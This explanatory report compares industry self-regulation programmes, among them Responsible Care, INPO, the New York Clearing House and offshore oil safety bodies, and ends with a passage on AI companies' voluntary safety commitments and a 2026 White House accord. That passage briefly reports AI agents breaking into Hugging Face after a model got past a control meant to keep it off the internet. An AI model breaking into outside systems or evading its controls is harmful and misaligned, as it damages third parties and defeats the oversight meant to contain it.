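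The programme could plausibly have made plants somewhat safer. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and answer for it in front of other chief executives is likely to pay more attention to safety. The programme also required plants to audit themselves, which should have uncovered some faults before they hurt anyone.

### The results from later years

In an appendix to their study of certification, Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a model much like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. If membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds, the effect ought to be visible in these later data as well.

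The instrument also changed direction between the studies. Companies with a high proportion of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join in the original study but, if anything, less likely to join in the newer data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran expected such companies to find the programme cheap because they had already paid for controls, while Li and colleagues expected them to be unwilling to spend even more on a voluntary scheme. Because both explanations are plausible, neither is much evidence that the instrument works as intended.

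The two periods overlap by only seven years, so both teams could be right about their own data. Li and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the programme may have helped at first, and that the rest of the industry then caught up.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, mainly examined whether outside auditors had made a difference. They followed 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 firms from 1996 to 2010, compared the change at members' facilities after 2005 with the change elsewhere, and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. In a companion study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) made the same comparison for emissions at 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect.

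The accident study could easily have missed a real improvement, because serious accidents are rare. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation on a larger sample of 20,281 yearly observations. They estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents a year per 100 facilities, with a margin of error of about 0.55 in either direction. Members had only about 0.8 a year per 100 facilities, so certification might have halved their accidents without the researchers being able to tell.

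Li and colleagues report that the association refused to give them its membership records despite repeated calls and emails. They had no membership data for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that any company that was a member in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

Certification may well have achieved little. The auditors looked at management systems in a minority of plants, and by then the law required most of what the programme did. A company that passed had shown it had a procedure for reducing pollution, but many companies outside the programme probably had one too.

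### Could the same programme prevent accidents and increase pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's two studies cover the same years and largely the same plants. Taken at face value, they imply that companies that joined Responsible Care had fewer explosions but released more toxic chemicals.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by how much a company gains from each kind of improvement. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often reduce the risk by paying more attention, without spending much, and workers have a strong reason to help because they are the ones in danger. Cutting toxic emissions tends to require new equipment or a redesigned process. Several of the chemicals in the federal register were not regulated, so a company might gain nothing by emitting less of them.

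This explains well why members would prevent accidents and leave pollution unchanged, but not why they would pollute 15.9% more than they would have outside the programme.

Membership may have taken some pressure off companies. King and Lenox compare it to insurance, because a member accused of causing damage could point to the programme as evidence that it had been careful. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that OSHA carried out fewer planned inspections of members than of other companies, and that those inspections were possibly more lenient. Planned inspections are better evidence of how OSHA treated members than other inspections are, because a recent accident or complaint does not trigger them. However, OSHA inspects for workplace safety, so if its leniency had made members careless, they should have had more accidents, but Finger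 and Gamper-Rabindran found the opposite. This explanation therefore requires environmental regulators or campaigners to have eased off too, and none of these studies measured whether they did.

Another possibility is that members reported more pollution without emitting more. Plants report their own emissions to the register. A company that starts auditing itself may find leaks it had missed, and its reported emissions would then rise even if its actual emissions did not. Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to overlook, so better reporting could raise the pollution figures without changing the accident figures. King and Lenox mention that members may have reported more carefully. Independent measurements of the air around members' plants could test this.

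There may also have been a direct trade-off between preventing accidents and reducing emissions. A plant manager with a fixed budget might repair pressure valves and put off buying a scrubber. Releasing gas can also prevent an explosion. Such a trade-off would fit both results, but nobody seems to have looked for one.

The simplest explanation is that at least one of the estimates is wrong. Both studies relied partly on the assumption that air pollution law made it cheaper for some companies to join, but in later data the companies most affected by that law were no more likely to join than others. The estimates that don't use this assumption mostly don't conflict. King and Lenox's more cautious result is that the programme did not reduce pollution, and matching suggests a moderate fall in accidents. A programme that mainly got senior managers to think about safety could have produced both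 results.

The members' neighbours would have gained from any explosions the programme prevented, but it had no measurable effect on the chemicals they breathed every day. If members improved at all, it seems to have been where improving also saved them money.

### What the industry's own figures can show

The American Chemistry Council publishes much more flattering numbers. *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) describes companies in the programme as five times safer than American manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. The council's yearly fact sheets give changes since 2017.

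| Change since 2017 | 2025 fact sheet | 2026 fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' injury and illness rate | −24% | −26% |
| Contractors' injury and illness rate | −6% | −11% |
| Most serious class of process safety events | −22% | −24% |
| Incidents during distribution | −35% | −26% |

*Figures from the American Chemistry Council.*

If members report accurately, most of these are real improvements. The exception is distribution, where incidents rose by about 14% between the two fact sheets, assuming both use the same starting point. In 2025 the association celebrated record lows in transport, process and worker safety incidents in an announcement titled *Responsible Care Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance*. The headline of its 2026 announcement included only the employee injury rate.

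A fall in injuries among members can't show what the programme contributed, because injuries might have fallen just as fast without it. The members' average would also improve if a company with a poor record left the association.

The claim that members are three times safer compares them with other companies, but it has the same problem as the raw figures from the 1990s. Members tend to be large companies that can afford safety departments, and they may do different work from the small firms that mix paints or bottle cleaning products. The injury rate also counts any injury that needs more than first aid, so a plant with very few cuts and sprains can have a low rate and still be at risk of an explosion.

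Members can be three times safer now and still have had more accidents per plant in the 1990s, because the first figure counts injuries per worker and the second counts accidents per plant. If a member's plant has 1.4 times as many accidents as another company's but three times as many workers, it has fewer than half as many accidents per worker. Neither figure measures how safe the same plant would have been outside the programme.

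The association claims less progress on pollution. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, which is less than 1% a year. There is no figure for companies outside the programme to compare this with.

Recent independent research has not established whether the programme makes plants safer. Companies in Malaysia had been adopting it since 1994, and 148 had pledged to follow it, but its effectiveness there was still unknown when *Assessing Responsible Care implementation for sustainability in Malaysian chemical industries* (2021) set out to evaluate it. In the United States, no published study seems to have compared members with similar non-members using data from after 2010. The association has the records such a study would need most: when each company joined and left, which plants auditors visited, and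 the process safety events at each plant.

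## Which other industry programmes raised safety, and what set them apart?

US nuclear reactors run much more reliably than in 1979, when their operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the usual example of self-regulation that worked. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. The best evidence that such a programme changed its members' results comes from an association of New York banks before 1914. There is less evidence that programmes for ski resorts and offshore oil companies worked.

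### How INPO puts pressure on a weak plant

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on INPO, Rees reports that industry officials remembered each nuclear company as an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies founded INPO two months later. Every company licensed to run a US reactor has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and it now has 22 members.

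*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, contains one of the fullest public descriptions of INPO. The commission was investigating the 2010 spill and looking for something that oil companies could copy.

At that time INPO sent about 20 people to each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. A manager will find it hard to mislead someone who does the same job at another plant. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and discuss their report. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and did not work from a checklist. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits,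 and it sends larger teams to weaker plants.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A plant graded 5 has to shut down, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

Every November, INPO's president met privately with the members' chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant was graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. The other executives had good reason to care, because an accident at the worst plant could close their own, and some offered to lend the weak plant their staff. At the dinner with all the conference guests, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with the top grade, 1.

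Companies also pay more to insure plants with lower grades. They insure against property damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight. The National Commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the company's cover, but no company had ever tested this.

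Accounts differ on how much the insurer sees. Congress's auditors, the GAO, wrote in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the insurer received copies of INPO's reports. Twenty years later, the National Commission wrote that the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but got no copies. INPO's latest account says its members have told it to make copies available to the insurer. All three agree that the insurer knows how each plant is doing, which is what matters for the premium.

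The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can fine a company or shut its plant, backs up INPO. When INPO finds something the law requires a company to report, it tells the company, and it goes to the NRC itself if the company does not report it. The NRC also has inspectors at every plant. Since 1990 they have had to read INPO's reports, but they may not keep copies or base enforcement on the reports.

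These pressures combined at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections. Its concerns led the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

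The case established INPO's reputation within the industry, but it also counts against the idea that peer pressure is enough. The company replaced its leaders at least three years after the first reports, and only after the regulator had closed the plant.

### Why INPO keeps its grades secret

The public never sees the grades. INPO officials told GAO that employees would be less frank with inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper, and that companies would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. Chief executives may also accept blunt criticism more readily from one another than from the public.

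INPO's secrecy could make it harder for the public to learn about safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The operators knew about the problem, but people living near the plants had less chance of finding out. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

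INPO keeps its grades secret, so companies cannot use them in advertising. It also stays out of media and lobbying campaigns for nuclear power. It therefore does little to improve the industry's image except by preventing accidents, whereas Responsible Care began with plant tours and advertisements.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

By 2010 the industry had cut collective radiation accident rates to about a sixth of their level in the 1980s, according to the National Commission, and automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical plant could deliver more than 93% of its maximum output. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates were close to record lows.

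The output figure is only indirect evidence about safety. Plants that seldom break down produce more and have fewer emergencies, but managers can also raise output by postponing maintenance. Progress has also been uneven. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO says its goal of halving serious equipment and operating events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging."

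Critics are less impressed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) listed 14 "near-misses" in 2010 that led the NRC to send special inspection teams, or about one near-miss for every seven reactors. The group has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

Even if reactors are much safer, INPO may not be the reason. Every operator joined, so there are no American reactors outside INPO for comparison. At least three other explanations are possible.

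The federal government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so stricter regulation and INPO began at almost the same time. The NRC carried out about 6,000 routine inspections a year in INPO's early years. A later reform, the Reactor Oversight Process, dates from 2000, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, so it could only have contributed to more recent gains.

INPO's inspections also replaced some federal ones. The NRC carried out special inspections of management at three plants in 1979 and ten in 1981. In 1982 it cut these to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff considered INPO's inspections more thorough, so plants may still have faced more scrutiny overall, but counting only INPO's visits would overstate the increase.

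From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these sales, together with mergers, were associated with about a 10% improvement in operating performance. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at the sold reactors and improved on some measures. INPO covered both sold and unsold reactors, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The progress made before the late 1990s must have had causes other than the sales.

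**Experience.** Operators had decades to learn how their reactors behave, and the average improved whenever a company closed a bad plant. But INPO exists partly to help operators learn, and without it they might have learned nothing from faults at other plants. Members must report the most urgent events within six working days, and INPO sends the lessons to everyone else. Members must also act on the recommendations in its two highest levels of warning.

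Failures of nuclear plants' main generators, the machines that produce the electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator faults rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits in 2004 and stopped them after performance improved, but by 2016 problems had increased and it was monitoring generators again. This is only rough evidence that the visits helped, because INPO steps in when a problem is unusually bad, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by better ones anyway.

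INPO could use its grades to run a much better test. A plant that just misses a 2 and gets a 3 is probably much like one that just earns a 2, but its chief executive has to answer for a worse grade in November. If the plants just below the line had fewer faults over the next two years than those just above it, the pressure would be working. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the grades are secret, though that secrecy may also help INPO succeed.

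### The bankers who policed one another

Yue and Ingram use the New York Clearing House Association as their main example of a club that protected a shared reputation by changing how its members behaved. Some Manhattan banks did not belong to the association, so its members can be compared with them.

Before the United States had a central bank, a single bank failure could ruin others. Depositors could not judge the health of their own bank, so when they heard that another had failed, they all withdrew their money. A sound bank might then fail because it had to sell its assets quickly at a steep discount.

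The banks founded the Clearing House in 1853 to settle the cheques they owed one another in one place. It later began lending to members during panics. A member could borrow loan certificates and use them to pay other members, which left it with more cash for worried depositors. The borrower paid 6 to 10% interest to the banks that had reserves to spare. An earlier scheme, in which members pooled their reserves, had been unpopular because cautious banks got nothing for supporting reckless ones.

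Lending to a competitor is safe only if the competitor is sound, so the Clearing House checked its members' finances. Members had to hold large reserves and report their condition every week, and the Clearing House could examine their books at any time, for example after a rumour. A majority of members had to approve each new one. A bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis could lose its privileges or its membership.

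Yue, Luo and Ingram (2009) estimated that membership in the Clearing House cut a bank's chance of failing by 56%, after adjusting for the kind of bank that joined. Members also avoided very risky business. Banks that never joined seem to have gained too, since the failure rate among all Manhattan's commercial banks was lower than before the Clearing House regulated its members, and no higher than under federal regulation after 1914.

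However, part of the 56% may have come from the emergency loans rather than greater caution. A loan can save a badly run bank, a remedy that has no equivalent after an explosion. The admissions committee may also have used information missing from the records to admit banks that were already safer.

The Clearing House looked after only its members. By the 1900s, trust companies were competing with banks for deposits, and the Clearing House did not admit them. In the panic of 1907 it refused to help them, which made the crisis much worse. The Federal Reserve took over the Clearing House's role in 1914.

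### When the wrong companies join

INPO avoided adverse selection by admitting every operator, and the Clearing House avoided it by voting on applicants. Many clubs accept any company in the industry that signs up. Lenox sorts companies into four groups by whether they join such a club and whether they improve. Leaders join and improve, while laggards join but do not improve, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Loners improve without joining, and free riders do neither.

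An invented example shows why careless companies can take over a club. Suppose the club's good name is worth 2 a year to a careful company and 6 to a careless one, which has more criticism to deflect. If membership costs 3 a year, only careless companies will join.

The club then hires auditors and expels any company that fails. A careful company can pass at no extra cost, but a careless one would have to spend another 5. Membership would now cost the careless company 8 for a benefit of 6, so it leaves. The careful company still has no reason to join, because it would pay 3 for a benefit of 2. Careful companies join only if outsiders notice the change and value membership more. If membership becomes worth 4 to a careful company and 7 to a careless one, the careful company gains 1 by joining and the careless one would lose 1.

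A club with strict rules can therefore end up with no members if customers and regulators ignore those rules. That may be one reason trade associations, which depend on their members' dues, are reluctant to introduce strict rules.

In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care and three other environmental programmes run by American trade associations. They used pollution records to see whether cleaner or dirtier companies had joined. They concluded that a programme without explicit penalties, such as expulsion, attracts the dirtier ones. Four programmes are very few for such a conclusion, and the associations differed in much more than their penalties.

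Sustainable Slopes, which the American ski industry's association launched in 2000, had the same problem. It had no outside audits, specific standards or penalties. In 2004, Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon compared ski resorts in the western United States using grades from a coalition of environmental groups, and found that participants had lower grades than other resorts. In 2006, with Charles Koerber, they extended the study to five years and found that participants were still no better overall, though they did better at conserving natural resources.

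The environmental groups marked resorts down heavily for expanding onto undeveloped land. A resort that saved energy but built new runs could therefore get a poor grade, which its owners might consider unfair. Still, a programme that made its members much greener should have raised their overall grades at least slightly.

### An audit that seems to have worked

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. Like the Responsible Care certificate, it requires a system for setting goals and reviewing progress but sets no limit on pollution. Outside auditors check the system, and the worst penalty for a site that fails is losing its certificate.

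Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash called this a "weak sword" and did not assume it would work. In two studies published in 2005, they examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others and complied better with air pollution law. Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and violations, and tried to correct for the possibility that better-run sites were more likely to seek certification.

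That correction is never certain to work, and facilities estimate their own emissions. But the result is more encouraging than the results for Responsible Care, whose auditors made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents.

The contrast is puzzling, because the two audits check similar things. One possible reason is that an ISO 14001 certificate usually belongs to a particular site, whereas Responsible Care's auditors visited only a fraction of each company's plants. Another is that customers cared about the ISO certificate. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get one, so a supplier that lost it could lose a contract. A chemical company that failed its Responsible Care audit risked trouble mainly with its own trade association.

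### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate concluded that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry.

Later accounts differ on whether the National Commission wanted oil companies to copy INPO or Responsible Care. The Commission's report proposes a safety institute based on INPO and adapted to the oil industry. It discusses Responsible Care in one paragraph, among examples of what companies had done after earlier disasters.

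The institute was to have its own inspectors, experts on loan from the companies, and strong backing from chief executives. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers. Members would also have to hold their contractors to the same rules, which mattered because nine of the eleven people killed had worked for Transocean, a contractor, not BP.

The National Commission foresaw several difficulties. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use only a few designs, but drilling rigs move around and work in very different conditions. Oil companies might not want competitors to see their technology. They would also need to know that cooperating on safety would not expose them to an antitrust case.

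The commissioners insisted that the institute should have nothing to do with the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and the government had turned some of them into regulations. One industry representative told the National Commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator." API had also fought for years against a rule that would have required every company to have a full safety management system.

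API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. Its director, Russell Holmes, describes a programme that shares lessons from real incidents, much as INPO does. But companies don't have to join the Center, and it has no equivalent of INPO's yearly meeting, where chief executives see one another's grades.

A 2023 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that most of the industry in the Gulf had become considerably better at managing disaster risk. Progress was uneven and critical gaps remained, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023). According to Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico Offshore Oil*, the review called the Center a good place for companies to work together on safety. But it found little evidence that the industry as a whole was doing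 so.

No one can say how much the Center contributed. The government created a new safety agency after the spill and made safety management systems compulsory, so companies would have had to improve even without the Center. The reviewers also had trouble measuring the improvement. Not every company takes part in the system for reporting near misses, and some measures of safety were still incomplete, according to Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil*.

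BP's record before the spill shows how the wrong measure can mislead. In 2009 the company reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and a neglected pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. Investigators found that BP's managers had watched and rewarded the prevention of slips and sprains but paid too little attention to fires, leaks and explosions.

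The oil companies did cooperate well on containing blowouts. Within three months of the explosion, four of the largest had committed $1 billion to a company that would keep equipment ready for the next one. The owners of such equipment can charge others to use it, which they can't do with prevention. A company that had not joined could use the equipment only by signing a contract, so free riding was much harder.

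### What the better programmes had in common

The table compares the programmes on five features that people often recommend for industry clubs. "Published results" means figures that let outsiders compare members.

| Programme | Outside audit | Power to expel or fine | Published results | Regulator in the background | Few, similar members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | By INPO and other members | Can suspend | No | Strong | Yes | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
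| New York Clearing House | By the club | Yes | In normal times | Weak | Yes | Far fewer failures |
| ISO 14001 | Yes | Can lose certificate | No | Strong | No | Somewhat less pollution |
| Responsible Care | Since 2005 | On paper | Mostly totals | Strong | No | No less pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Sustainable Slopes | No | No | No | Some | Similar, not few | No overall benefit found |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Yes | Little sign of use | Mostly totals | Strong | No | Unknown |

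**Having few, similar members** is the feature that best fits the results. INPO has 22 members and the Clearing House had 50 to 60. Within each group, members did much the same work, so they could understand one another's mistakes. The Clearing House's members were also all in one city, so a banker who cheated would have lost friends and business partners as well as a membership.

Programmes with real penalties also tend to have better results, but the formal power to expel members is a poor guide to how much they have to fear. Responsible Care seems never to have used that power, and INPO has hardly needed to. What a company would lose by leaving seems to matter more. A bank outside the Clearing House had no emergency credit. A reactor operator outside INPO might have no insurance, and a car-parts supplier without an ISO 14001 certificate could lose its biggest customer. A chemical company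 that left Responsible Care lost little beyond its place in the trade association.

Penalties of this kind also avoid a legal problem. Lenox points out that fines imposed by a group of competitors are likely to raise antitrust concerns. FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, has legal authority to fine its members, but most industry clubs do not. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and a customer can stop buying from it, without needing permission.

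Outside audits alone do not distinguish the programmes that worked from those that did not. Audits were associated with lower pollution under ISO 14001 but made no visible difference under Responsible Care. INPO's inspectors are not even independent in the usual sense, since the industry pays them and many work for other members. They may find more than an outsider would because they know the work so well.

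**Published results.** Publishing members' results cannot be essential, because INPO does not publish its grades. New York banks' weekly figures normally appeared in the newspapers, but in a panic the Clearing House released only the totals so that depositors could not pick out the weakest bank. In both cases, people who could do something about a weak member saw its results even when the public did not. Publication may matter more where no such group exists.

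Almost every programme had **a regulator**, including those that failed, so a regulator is clearly not enough. There is better evidence that doing without one is dangerous. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed." Electricity companies persuaded the government to let them manage coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

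The Clearing House did well with little government help, but its members faced the threat of a bank run. A run could destroy a careless bank within days, and it penalised carelessness more reliably than most accidents do.

Differences in government regulation can also matter more than any industry club. The National Commission found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often, per hour worked, in US waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators had long required companies to show how they would control the dangers of each installation. The work and the weather also differ, so regulation may not explain the whole gap.

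Six programmes are too few to show which of these features matter. Results are known for only five, and the two strongest, INPO and the Clearing House, were the only ones with few and similar members. That match could easily be luck. If each of the five features belonged to two of the five programmes at random, and none had any effect, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one feature matched the two strongest programmes exactly.

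The features also occur together. A small group of similar companies can more easily inspect one another and agree on penalties, and its size may matter only for that reason. The outcomes are hardly comparable, because bank failures, toxic waste and reactor shutdowns have different causes, and a method that prevents one may not prevent another.

A new club could produce much better evidence by planning for it from the start. The National Commission expected an oil safety institute to introduce its inspections gradually, because there were too many rigs to visit at once. The institute could have inspected the most dangerous rigs first and the rest in random order. For the first few years, the rigs not yet inspected would have served as a comparison group, which INPO never had.

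## What have AI companies agreed among themselves, and does it reach careless deployers?

By December 2026, the largest AI developers had a joint safety organisation, two sets of promises to the White House and a plan for a standards body. None of these has an announced penalty for breaking a commitment, and they cover very few of the businesses that deploy agents. Certificates for AI agents also exist, but they are voluntary and mainly suit companies that sell agents.

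### The Frontier Model Forum and the promises of 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum develops methods for testing models, supports outside safety research and lets members warn one another privately about attacks and weaknesses. INPO similarly passes one nuclear plant's lessons on to the rest, but it also inspects and grades its members. The Forum has announced no inspections, grades or fines.

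In the same month, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. For example, they promised to let outsiders look for dangerous faults in their models before release, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, Salesforce and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple signed in 2024.

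### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

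A company that scored zero may still have guarded its models, because Wang and colleagues could score only public information and security teams have good reasons to keep some defences secret. But a company can disclose that it has a programme against theft by its own staff without helping a thief. If it discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise.

A high score does not prove that a company is safe, either, because the scores measure openness, which makes failures easier to discover but not necessarily less likely. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

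The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed them, and some of those were already testing their models before 2023. Researchers studying Responsible Care could at least compare members with chemical companies that had not joined.

Companies have kept later promises unevenly too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models by February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline as well, and published one later in 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Neither company faced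 a penalty for being late.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. He published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Duball and Londono, 2026) calls the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The published title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

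The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, although some reports list xAI, now part of SpaceX, instead of SpaceX itself. Nvidia and SpaceX were not members of the Frontier Model Forum when they signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon are members but did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This includes making sure models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

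The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on the following deadlines with the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
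| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

*Deadlines from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.*

The companies already followed several of the accord's practices and had controls meant to prevent cyberattacks, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). These controls do not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past one that should have kept it off the internet. A promise to have controls would not have prevented this, but an outsider who tested them beforehand might have found the weakness. The external audit is therefore probably the most useful part of the accord.

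How useful it is will depend on details the companies have not announced. Stan points out that they have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline in the table before an auditor had examined anything. The standards due in January are also internal, so each company may be able to set its own, as members of Responsible Care did with their targets.

The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, but it shows every plant's grade to all the other chief executives. The accord does not require a company to tell its competitors about a bad audit. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they could compare audits at those meetings.

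Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. If a company ignored it, its auditor could still resign, or the administration could stop buying its products, as Trump ordered in his separate dispute with Anthropic in February. But a penalty that depends on the president's mood is hard to predict, and he might impose it for a company's politics as easily as for its carelessness.

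Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had formally adopted a charter since the signing. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force can call the companies to a meeting and ask about their progress, which gives them some reason to keep the dates. This power is much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a reactor.

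California has a stronger way to enforce promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Unlike the accord, which requires an audit but has no fines, the law does not require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state.

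### How FINRA works, and what a voluntary copy would lack

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also discussing a standards body for AI. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The idea came from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs specialists and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

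Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It covers more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 people. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or ban those who break the rules. Its members fund it through fees, and larger firms generally pay more.

FINRA is only partly self-regulatory. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the American public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of its rules, usually after public comment. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free database, so customers can look up a broker before investing.

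A body that the AI companies set up on their own would lack this legal support. Suppose it finds a serious fault in a new model, and fixing it would delay the release by two months. If each month of delay costs the developer $500 million in lost sales, obeying costs $1 billion. A developer that values its membership at less than that would do better to leave and release the model anyway. A brokerage firm cannot escape FINRA this way, because if it leaves, it usually has to stop dealing with the public.

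The SEC's role also protects firms that did not write the rules. A small broker can object to a proposed rule before the SEC approves it, and appeal if FINRA applies it unfairly. A small AI company that disliked a voluntary body's rules might be able to complain only to its competitors.

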